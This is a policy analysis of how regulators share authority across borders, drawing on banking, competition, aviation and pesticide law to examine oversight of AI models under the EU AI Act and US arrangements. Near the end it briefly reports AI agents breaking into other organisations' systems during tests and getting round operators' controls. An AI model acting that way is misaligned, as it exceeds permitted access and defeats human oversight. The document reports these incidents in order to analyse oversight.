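Regulators use mediation when the law automatically sends unresolved disputes to the mediator. If medicines agencies don't agree within the 60 days, their dispute is referred without either having to accuse the other of anything. Ireland likewise had to refer the WhatsApp dispute, whether or not it wanted a ruling. Banking supervisors usually don't use mediation, because they have to choose to escalate a disagreement with another supervisor.

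Regulators also use mediation when they cannot get what they want alone. A French data protection authority that considers an Irish draft decision too weak ordinarily cannot fine Meta on its own, so its main chance to change the outcome is to object. National AI regulators in separate sovereign states would be closer to the banking supervisors. Each could restrict a model at home without others' approval, and would gain from mediation only if another country's decision affected it. A decision to let a developer publish a model's weights would affect other countries, but a decision about a chatbot would affect them less because each could block it.

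A regulator that thinks a product is dangerous now may be unwilling to wait for mediation. The GDPR therefore lets any authority concerned take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, and ask the Board to make them final. In July 2023 Norway's authority used this power to ban Meta from showing personalised advertising without consent, and that October the Board told Ireland's authority to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. In 2021, however, the Board refused Hamburg's request for final measures against Facebook's use of WhatsApp data, so Hamburg's temporary ban remained local.

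## Central decisions that bind only under set conditions

Many laws use conditional binding, in which a central body only advises, or does nothing, until a defined event makes its decisions binding. The GDPR does this for emergency bans. A medicines dispute goes to EMA's committee only if the coordination group fails to agree. Under the EU AI Act's safeguard procedure, an objection can lead to central review of a national restriction.

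Anyone who drafts such a rule has four choices to make:

1. The trigger is the event that activates the central power. It can be a number, such as a bank's size, an act, such as a regulator's objection, or the central body's own judgement that it needs to step in.
2. The default is the result if nobody acts, which may be approval, refusal or the national decision.
3. The time limit is how long a body has to act before the default applies.
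4. The exit is what a country can lawfully do if it disagrees with the result. It might opt out of one rule, leave the whole arrangement or have no way out.

A small change to the trigger can greatly change the central body's workload. In the earlier example, each of the five regulators wrongly refuses 10% of safe models and wrongly clears 5% of unsafe ones. If one refusal brings in the central body, it must examine 41% of safe models. If two refusals are required, it examines only 8% of them and still sees nearly every unsafe model. But if all five regulators miss the same danger, neither trigger will work, because nobody will refuse the model.

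### Bank licences and the meaning of silence

Under Article 14 of the regulation on the European Central Bank's supervisory role, reproduced in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, a company that wants to open a bank in the euro area applies to the national supervisor. If the company does not meet the conditions in national law, the supervisor rejects the application without involving the ECB. If it does, the supervisor sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence.

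The ECB then has ten working days to object, and can extend this once by another ten. It may object only if the company does not meet the conditions in EU law, and it must give written reasons. If it does not object in time, the draft legally becomes the ECB's decision. Either body can therefore stop a new bank from getting a licence, but the ECB does not have to actively approve one.

Ten days is very short for judging a bank. The rule is workable because national supervisors must tell the ECB about an application soon after it arrives, so the ECB's staff can study it during the national review. The ECB also received only 14 applications in 2025, down from 29 in 2021.

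The default matters much more when the central body can't keep up. Suppose a national regulator and a central evaluator must both clear a model, with the error rates above and independent mistakes:

| Central evaluator's reviews | Unsafe models cleared | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| It finishes all of them in time | 0.25% | 19% |
| It finishes half, and silence means consent | 2.6% | 14.5% |
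| It finishes half, and silence means refusal | 0.13% | 59.5% |

When half the reviews are unfinished, treating the evaluator's silence as consent lets through about ten times as many unsafe models, while treating it as refusal keeps most safe models off the market. An evaluator that tested every new version of every frontier model would have a much heavier workload than the ECB has with bank licences, so the drafters would need to allow for a backlog when deciding how to treat silence.

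### Taking over the supervision of a bank

The ECB licenses all euro-area banks but directly supervises only the significant ones. A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion. The three most significant banks in each country usually count too. On January 1, 2026, the ECB directly supervised 112 banks or banking groups, while national authorities supervised about 1,800 smaller ones.

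Under Article 6(5)(b), the ECB can also take over a smaller bank when this is "necessary to ensure consistent application of high supervisory standards". It can do so at the national supervisor's request, or on its own initiative after consulting that supervisor. Deciding whether this condition is met requires judgement, and one factor the ECB considers is whether the national supervisor has ignored its instructions.

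Enria (2020), then chair of the ECB's supervisory board, described in a letter how the ECB had used this power. By early 2020 it had taken over supervision of 11 of more than 2,500 smaller banks. It expected ten of them to meet the criteria for significance soon, including five that were moving business into the euro area because of Brexit. Latvia's supervisor asked it to take over the eleventh in April 2019. Four months later the ECB declared that bank failing or likely to fail, and in February 2020 it withdrew the bank's licence. By Enria's account, defiance by a national supervisor was not the reason for any of the 11 takeovers.

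### Taking over a competition case

Until 2004, companies asked the European Commission in advance to clear agreements that might restrict competition. The OECD describes how Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system. The Commission and national authorities now pursue breaches after they occur, and both apply the same EU rules. The *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) calls this "a system of parallel competences".

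The Commission kept the power to take over cases from national authorities. Under Article 11(6), once the Commission opens formal proceedings in a case, national authorities can no longer apply the EU rules to it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but doesn't need its consent. National authorities must also tell the Commission at least 30 days before adopting a decision that finds a breach, which gives the Commission time to step in.

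The Commission has said that, once national authorities have settled which of them will handle a case, it will normally take the case over only for certain reasons. These include authorities planning conflicting decisions, a national decision that would clearly contradict settled case law, and undue delay.

This leaves room for inconsistent results. In Amazon's case, the Commission had the power to prevent them but chose not to use it. In November 2020 it opened proceedings over how Amazon chose which sellers to feature on its product pages. The proceedings covered the whole European Economic Area except Italy, where the national authority was already investigating similar conduct. Amazon wanted a single investigation, but the EU courts held that it could not challenge Italy's exclusion. Italy fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion in December 2021. A year later the Commission accepted Amazon's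 promises to change its practices elsewhere and imposed no fine.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a similar power for itself in consumer law, according to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*. It could investigate large companies whose conduct harms, or is likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Once it opened proceedings, national authorities could no longer pursue the same company on the same facts. A practice that harmed consumers in only five countries would remain a national matter.

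### Ways out

EU countries outside the euro can choose to join the ECB's supervision. Their central banks have no seat on the Governing Council, which formally adopts the ECB's decisions, so the rules give these countries a way out. A country that disagrees with a draft from the supervisory board has five working days to give its reasons, and the Governing Council has another five to decide. The country can then ask to leave immediately. If it does, the decision will not bind it, but it can't rejoin for three years. Bulgaria and Croatia joined on these terms in 2020. Neither left, and both lost this exit when they adopted the euro.

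The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes opting out much easier. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect after about three months unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs, within 60 days if the standard has been amended. Standards therefore apply by default, but a state can opt out of one and keep the benefits of the rest.

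Opting out has some consequences. If an aircraft falls short of an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission from every foreign state it enters. Over the high seas, states cannot opt out of the rules of the air. Disagreement would do the most harm there, because two aircraft following different rules could collide.

Article 33 separately requires states to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. In June 1979, after a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign ones from US airspace. European regulators cleared their own DC-10s later that month, but the American ban lasted until July 13. British Caledonian and other airlines sued, and a US appeals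 court ruled in 1981, two years after the ban ended, that barring the foreign aircraft had violated Article 33.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, came less than five months after the first, in Indonesia. The three main regulators then acted on these dates:

| | Grounded the aircraft | Let it fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 |
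| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in the reverse order of their groundings. China's regulator justified its grounding by noting that both crashes involved nearly new aircraft and happened soon after take-off. The FAA had much the same information, but said on March 12 that it saw no basis for a grounding. It reversed its decision the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data. Most of the two-day gap therefore came from different thresholds for acting, and it ended when the FAA received new evidence.

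The later gap was much longer. Europe's regulator, EASA, ran its own test flights and cleared the aircraft 70 days after the FAA. It let pilots silence a false stall warning that shook the control column, and temporarily restricted autopilot use in some high-precision landings. China cleared the aircraft 379 days after the FAA, having asked for approved design changes, proper pilot training and clear findings from the crash investigations. China's poor relations with the United States and its development of a competing aircraft may also have affected the timing, but it is hard to tell how much. Chinese airlines resumed commercial MAX flights only in January 2023.

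ICAO had no power to settle either difference. It sets minimum standards and audits how well states apply them, but cannot certify, ground or clear an aircraft. The duty to recognise foreign certificates didn't help much, because it does not limit what a state does with aircraft on its own register. China could therefore keep Chinese-registered jets grounded for as long as it liked.

Foreign aircraft raised a harder legal question. On March 12, 2019, two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back in mid-air because Britain had just closed its airspace to the MAX. Turkey could have argued that Britain had to accept its certificates, and Britain could have replied that the crashes cast doubt on whether the design met the minimum standards. ICAO's Council can rule on disputes about the Convention, but it did not decide one on the merits until May 2025, when it found that Russia had breached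 the Convention over the shooting down of flight MH17. That case took more than three years, which is too slow to help with a grounding.

### Paying only for the disagreements that matter

The main argument for conditional binding is that states need to give up control only where disagreement is harmful. Suppose a country's regulators make 100 decisions a year. Handing one to a central body does the country 1 unit of harm, because the central decision fits local needs less well. In five cases, an unresolved disagreement with other countries would do it 15 units of harm, and in the rest it would do none. Keeping every decision national then does 75 units of harm, and handing over all of them does 100. If central decisions bind in exactly those five cases, the total harm is only 5 units.

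The ECB's powers fit this argument fairly well. The preamble to its supervisory regulation cites the harm that a bank's failure can do in other countries, and a bank's size is a rough measure of that harm. The ban on opting out over the high seas fits even better. The MAX case also fits, though less obviously. China's long grounding of the plane imposed most of its costs on Chinese airlines and Boeing and did little direct harm to passengers elsewhere, so other governments had no strong reason to accept a world regulator that could overrule China.

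A binding world decision in March 2019 might also have made things worse. If the deciding body had deferred to the FAA, which had certified the design, the MAX could have kept flying in China and Europe for another day or two. A trigger based on the number of national groundings might have worked better. If five groundings had required every country to suspend the aircraft pending a review, the United States would have had to act a day earlier. But nobody could have used the same rule to determine when China's caution in 2021 had gone on too long.

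### Disputed triggers

The benefits in the example depend on the trigger selecting the right cases. If it misses two of the five costly disagreements and selects ten harmless cases, the total cost rises from 5 to 43, still well below the 75 for national control. If it misses four and selects 20 harmless ones, the cost is 81, and the country would have done better without a central body.

Numerical thresholds are harder to dispute than judgements, but companies still dispute them. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German state development bank with more than €30 billion in assets, argued that national supervision was sufficient because its risk was low. It lost at the Court of Justice in May 2019. Later that month the EU adopted a directive that exempted it and similar German banks. The fixed €30 billion threshold had left the bank little to argue in court, but its supporters could still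 persuade legislators to change who was covered.

In competition law, the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same case. Slovak Telekom argued that the Slovak authority had lost its power to punish the company because the Commission had also opened proceedings against the company. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a national authority loses its power over a case only if the Commission's proceedings concern the same companies, alleged conduct, product and geographic markets, and period. The two investigations concerned different telecoms services, so the Slovak authority kept its power. Regulators of frontier models would face this problem often, since a central proceeding on one version might not cover the next version or a product that another company had built on it.

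For the MAX, the disputed condition was whether the aircraft's certificates met the minimum standards, which was close to the safety question the regulators disagreed about. When a condition depends on the answer to the original dispute, each side has a reason to deny that the condition has been met.

### Powers that are seldom used

A reserve power can influence a national authority without being used. Suppose the authority would gain 1 unit by ignoring a central body's guidance and lose 10 if that body took over the case. It will comply as long as it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 10%. If the authority believes the central body will never act, the power has no effect.

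The small number of takeovers does not show which of these is happening. National authorities told the European Commission that the competition system worked well and had led to more enforcement, according to its *Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (2024). That could mean they follow the rules because of the Commission's reserve power, or that they like a system in which the Commission seldom interferes with them.

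Withdrawn applications are better evidence that a threat works. When the ECB signals that it may reject a candidate for a senior post at a significant bank, the bank tends to withdraw the application, as happened in 30 cases in 2025. One licence application also ended that year after a negative assessment. Banks clearly believe that the ECB will refuse. But the ECB decides such cases routinely, whereas taking over a bank's supervision from an unwilling national supervisor would mean starting a conflict with another supervisor it works with.

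The ECB's reluctance to take over the supervision of smaller banks may have mattered in the case of Greensill Bank in Bremen. The German supervisor, which oversaw the bank, froze its business in March 2021 after finding that the bank could not prove that some of its claimed assets existed. German banks' deposit insurance paid out about €2.7 billion. The ECB had the legal power to take over supervision earlier but did not use it. It may have lacked the necessary information, and the German supervisor had already ordered a special audit, so an earlier takeover might not have prevented the losses.

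## How the EU divides authority over AI models and AI systems

The EU's AI Act divides authority by what is being supervised, whereas the ECB and national supervisors divide banks mainly by size. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task. The Act calls the products that companies build from these models AI systems, and national authorities supervise most of them. A model becomes a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window, standing instructions and filters.

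The argument for this division is that many products use the same few models. If each of the 27 EU countries tested the same 20 models, they would run 540 tests in total, whereas one central body would run only 20. With central testing, national authorities can concentrate on how products differ, such as whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The drawback is that when a product's danger comes from its model, the authority that finds the problem may have no power to fix it.

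### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

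The powers increase in severity:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can bring in independent experts, and demand access to the model and its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
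4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but they bind in practice because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Unlike with medicines licences, governments do not vote on any of these decisions. The limits that *Meroni* set on delegating power to outside bodies do not restrict the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission.

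Two other bodies, the AI Board and the scientific panel, have advisory roles. The Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model but does not need its agreement. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate the model, but the Office may decide not to.

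### No approval before release

Under the Act, a general-purpose model doesn't need approval before its release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training, so the Commission may hear of a model well before the public does. But the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model, and the lack of a reply doesn't count as approval.

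*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is doubtful as a general statement, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including a lead negotiator of the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. A Commission spokesman replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

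The Commission's reading is easiest to defend when a test has already harmed someone outside the laboratory, because the harm is then no longer part of the developer's own research. This reading would let the Commission respond to an accident but would not give inspectors a right to examine each new model in advance. The EU can also fail to get access to a model for reasons unrelated to the Act. After the American export order, it took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again.

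The EU's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain tools for hiring, credit scoring and identifying people, start to apply in December 2027. Most providers will assess their own systems, but a few kinds of system will need a third-party assessment before sale, a requirement that does not exist for models.

### Which systems the amendments moved to the AI Office

The 2024 version of the Act let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) widened this power and made it exclusive. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems.

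One group consists of systems based on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even then:

- systems related to products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and toys
- safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so far as they fall under Article 74(6)
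- systems for the administration of justice

The other group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, these are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For this group, it does not matter who developed the model.

The AI Office has power over the providers of these systems. It has power over an organisation that uses them only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A bank whose staff use OpenAI's chatbot therefore answers to its national authority for that use.

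| Object | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A shop's chatbot, built on another company's model | National authority |
| A medical device, built on its maker's own model | National authority |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

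These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. When the AI Office investigates a system, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. The articles on models give it no comparable right of entry. If a chatbot runs on its developer's own model, the Office could probably learn a good deal about the model by inspecting the chatbot.

National authorities lost influence in exchange. Before the AI Office bans one of these systems from a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market, but the authority cannot stop the ban. According to the amendments' preamble, the legislators wanted to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". For the best-known chatbots, they did this by taking the decision away from the 27 member states, so one country cannot ban ChatGPT on its own under the AI Act. It can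 still do so under other laws. Italy based its orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek on the GDPR, which the amendments did not change in this respect.

### A national ban and the safeguard procedure

Articles 79 to 81 govern what happens when one country bans a system that remains under national control and other countries allow it. Suppose a small company sells an app that makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, using an image model published by another developer. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate such pictures without the consent of the person shown. An authority in one country investigates the app and finds a breach.

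The authority must first tell the company to correct the fault or withdraw the app, and can give it at most 15 working days. If the problem reaches beyond its own territory, it also informs the Commission and the other countries. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority takes provisional measures, which can include a ban on its national market, and notifies the Commission and the other countries again. This notification starts the clock:

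| After the notification | Most breaches | Prohibited practices, such as the app |
|---|---|---|
| Time for another authority or the Commission to object | 3 months | 30 days |
| Time for the Commission to decide, if someone objects | 6 months | 60 days |

If nobody objects in time, the national ban legally counts as justified, and all other countries must promptly restrict the system too. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides whether the ban is justified. If it is, every country must take appropriate measures, such as removing the app from its market. If not, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

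The same procedure applies when a provider has wrongly classified its product as not high-risk. Under Article 80, the national authority can order the provider to treat the product as high-risk, and the deadlines above apply if the provider does not correct the problem. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The authority can demand changes, and the Commission again decides whether the demand was justified, but the article sets no deadline for that decision.

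Of the four design choices in the previous section, the default is the most unusual here. A bank can open if the ECB doesn't object to its licence, whereas a national ban on an AI system extends to the whole EU if no one objects. One strict authority can therefore set the outcome for all 27 countries if the others either don't notice the ban or don't mind it.

How well this works depends on whether the other authorities pay attention. Suppose that a ban is mistaken, and that each of the other 26 authorities has an independent 5% chance of studying it closely enough to object. The chance that at least one does is 74%. But in November 2026 Politico reported, according to the news site mitk.am, that 16 governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing an authority. Six had chosen nobody and ten had made only provisional decisions. If only the 11 countries with finished appointments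 take part, ten can object to a ban by the eleventh, and the chance that at least one does falls to 40%. The Commission can still object by itself. A country without an authority must also enforce any ban that spreads to it, but has nobody to do so.

The Commission's decision binds countries, so a company may have to contest a separate order in each one, though it may also be able to challenge the decision directly. Under a similar clause in EU machinery law, the Commission upheld a Danish ban on a small loader in 2013, and the EU's General Court heard and rejected the manufacturer's challenge in 2015. No dispute over an AI system is known to have gone through the procedure yet, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

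### When the fault lies in the model

The division between models and systems is hardest to apply when a national authority finds a chatbot dangerous because of its underlying model. For example, the authority might discover that a chatbot will give any user working instructions for making a nerve agent. The authority's powers depend on who made the chatbot.

If the model's developer also made the chatbot, only the AI Office can act under the AI Act. The national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and cites the rule the company has probably broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. Four months is a long time for a suspected danger of this kind. By comparison, the Italian data protection authority restricted DeepSeek two days after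 it first questioned the company.

If a travel company built the chatbot on another company's model, the authority has power over the chatbot but may find that it breaks no rule. The safeguard procedure applies to systems that fail to meet the Act's requirements, and a travel chatbot has few to meet because it is not high-risk. It might comply just by identifying itself as a machine, in which case the authority might have to use general product safety law instead. Even a successful ban would remove only that chatbot, and every other product that uses the model would continue to give the same instructions.

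To deal with the cause, the authority has to turn to EU bodies. Under Article 88(2), it can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, but the Commission has no deadline for replying because the four-month limit added by the amendments applies only to systems. If the authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days supply the information it considers relevant. The authority could also pass its findings to the scientific panel, which might then issue an alert.

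The Commission's decision reaches much further than the national one. If it has the model withdrawn, every company that depends on the model must find another, and no national authority can exempt a product by declaring it safe. If the developer has published the weights, existing copies will still exist. A national authority can still ban a product built on a model that the Commission has left alone, because the model may be unsuitable for that particular use.

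The Act has no special rule for cases where the AI Office has evaluated a model and found it acceptable, but a national authority then bans a hiring tool built on it because it thinks the model is unreliable. The company would presumably ask a friendlier country to object, which would send the dispute to the Commission. The Commission would then have to rule on a finding that contradicts its own. It therefore has the final say on systems as well as models whenever somebody objects. National authorities have much less independence than the division between models and systems suggests, although that division does settle who examines what.

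### Pesticides

For decades, EU pesticide law has given different bodies authority over a component and over the products made from it. The Commission approves active substances, the chemicals that kill the pest, after a scientific review by the European Food Safety Authority and a vote by governments. National authorities then authorise the products that farmers buy, which mix an active substance with other ingredients. A product cannot be sold unless its active substance is approved.

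Because soil, climate and crops vary, the law divides the EU into three zones. A company that wants to sell a product in several countries in a zone has one of them assess it. The others have 120 days to decide, and must base their decisions on that assessment. They can refuse if conditions in their own territory would make the risk unacceptable and no safety measure would be enough.

In case C-308/22, a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice how far a country may depart from the assessing country's conclusions. The Dutch authority, the Ctgb, had authorised an insecticide called Closer on the basis of another country's assessment. PAN Europe, an association that campaigns against pesticides, asked the Dutch court to annul the authorisation. According to Cuatrecasas' *CJEU ruling*, it argued that the Ctgb had failed to use the latest scientific knowledge, including newer guidance on harm to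 bees.

In *PAN Europe (Closer)* (April 2024), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a country may depart from the assessment if it has the most reliable scientific and technical data, the assessing country did not take those data into account, and they show an unacceptable risk to health or the environment. A claimant can also contest the assessment in the courts of the country that relied on it. The Ctgb's interpretation is that the judgment "allows – but does not obligate" the authority to depart (*Use of data according to current state of science*).

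The Ctgb changed its methods for all applications pending on November 1, 2024 or submitted later. The change affects how long an assessment takes and how many staff it needs, because an authority that may look beyond another authority's work has to repeat some of it. In a later letter, PAN Europe still accused the Ctgb of misinterpreting the verdicts.

The Court accepted that countries may decide differently when they have different evidence, but it did not hold that a country may do so merely because it tolerates less risk than its neighbour. The same rule would suit AI testing fairly well. A national authority could act if it found a new way round a model's safeguards, but not merely because it disliked the result of a test report that every authority had read. In practice the two cases may be hard to separate, because an authority that wants to refuse a product has a motive to look for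 new evidence.

Central decisions on substances are harder for countries to avoid. In 2022, while the Dutch case was running, the Commission restricted sulfoxaflor, the active substance in Closer, to permanent greenhouses, and countries had to change their authorisations to match. Countries can grant emergency permits for products otherwise barred from the market, but in 2023 the Court ruled in a Belgian case on treated seeds that they cannot use such permits to allow what the EU has expressly banned (covered in Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*).

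The comparison with AI breaks down over timing:

| | Pesticides | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The Commission approves the substance before anyone may use it | No approval; the Commission can act against a model later |
| Product | A national authority authorises it before sale | Mostly the provider's own check; a national authority can act later |
| Disagreement between countries | A country may depart from another's assessment on better data | A country may object to another's ban, and the Commission decides |

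A pesticide authority always starts from an official finding about the active substance, but an AI authority examining a chatbot may have no official finding about the model, because the AI Office may never have tested it. The model also tends to matter more than the active substance does. Two chatbots that use the same model will often share its worst faults, whereas a pesticide's effect on bees depends heavily on the dose, the crop and the time of year.

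### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The office sent two sets of requests, which may have gone out on different days. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

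According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company has no duty under the amended Act to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request under Article 91, and Mondaq treats the requests as binding. A model provider that ignores one because of its title may therefore risk a fine.

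The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. It had found the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On November 6 the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that investigations were possible.

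By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines under the Act's rules on models or any orders to restrict a model. It had been enforcing those rules for only four months, and the GDPR cases took years. The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its powers, so nobody knows how it would handle an American developer that refused to withdraw a model.

Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as caution does. The office had about 125 staff in October, by AFP's count, and they also work on research and guidance, among other things. In July the Commission had announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). There seems to be no public figure for how many people work in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine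 the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it will depend largely on what developers and outside testers tell it. The amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a discussion paper proposing a much earlier role for the EU. A Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would work with developers during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on models they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, argues that developers' voluntary promises are not enough, according to 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The experts would need vetting and security clearance, and Hungary also wants a network of national contact points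 for cases where a provider loses control of a model (caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

Such a team would measure a model, judge its risk and decide whether work on it could continue. It would see evidence that the AI Office now has to request by letter, and it could act before a dangerous model escaped from a test. But the EU would have to change the Act's exclusion of testing and development. Most of the leading laboratories are also in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter a company's offices, so the EU could only make access for the team a condition of selling in Europe. A developer might then release its newest models elsewhere first, and the team would miss the models it was set up to watch.

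Embedded experts might also grow close to the developers they work beside, and a team that had approved each stage of a model's development would find it awkward to condemn the finished model. Banking supervisors face the same risk when they place staff inside large banks. Hungary's record on the existing law also weakens its case, since it was among the six countries that had still not chosen an AI authority in November.

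Finland and Estonia have asked, more modestly, for an EU plan for serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November and will return to it on February 5, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

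## Government evaluators without a veto in the United States and the United Kingdom

Unlike the European Commission, the American and British testing bodies cannot make a developer withdraw a model. Their findings matter only if someone else acts on them. The developer may fix a flaw before launch, a ministry may use powers it already has, or banks and power companies may get time to repair their software.

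Developers will often, but not always, act on a bad evaluation result out of self-interest. Suppose a developer gains 10 units by releasing a model now and would lose 100 if the model caused a disaster. It will release the model unless it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the public would also gain 10 but would lose 1,000, the public would want to stop the release at any chance above 1%. An evaluator without a veto can change the developer's mind if it puts the chance at 20%, but if it puts the chance at 5%, the developer will release the model against the public's interest.

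A government can narrow this gap by making developers afraid to ignore its requests. If a developer loses 8 units by ignoring a request, it gains only 2 from a release and will hold the model back at any chance of harm above 2%. But if it loses 12, it will hold back even a harmless model. Informal pressure can therefore partly substitute for a veto, but it can also block releases that no sensible regulator would refuse.

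### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 invites developers to cooperate with the government in stages. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is "covered", meaning that its cyber capabilities cross the NSA's threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government 30 days of early access under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model next, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

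The order doesn't mention CAISI, the American testing center. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, which is CAISI's parent agency.

CAISI's testing rests on separate agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not require NIST to publish the results. Google, Microsoft and xAI also test models with CAISI, according to The Next Web. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on this work, which covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to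 someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

The order does not provide for a decision after the review. The developer still chooses whether and when to release the model, and the government's findings have no legal force. An administration that wants to stop a release has to use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

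The Congressional Research Service points out that the process will miss risks if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. CAISI's budget is $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little for systematic testing and calls for at least $100 million a year.

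In autumn 2026, CAISI also issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing. They include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

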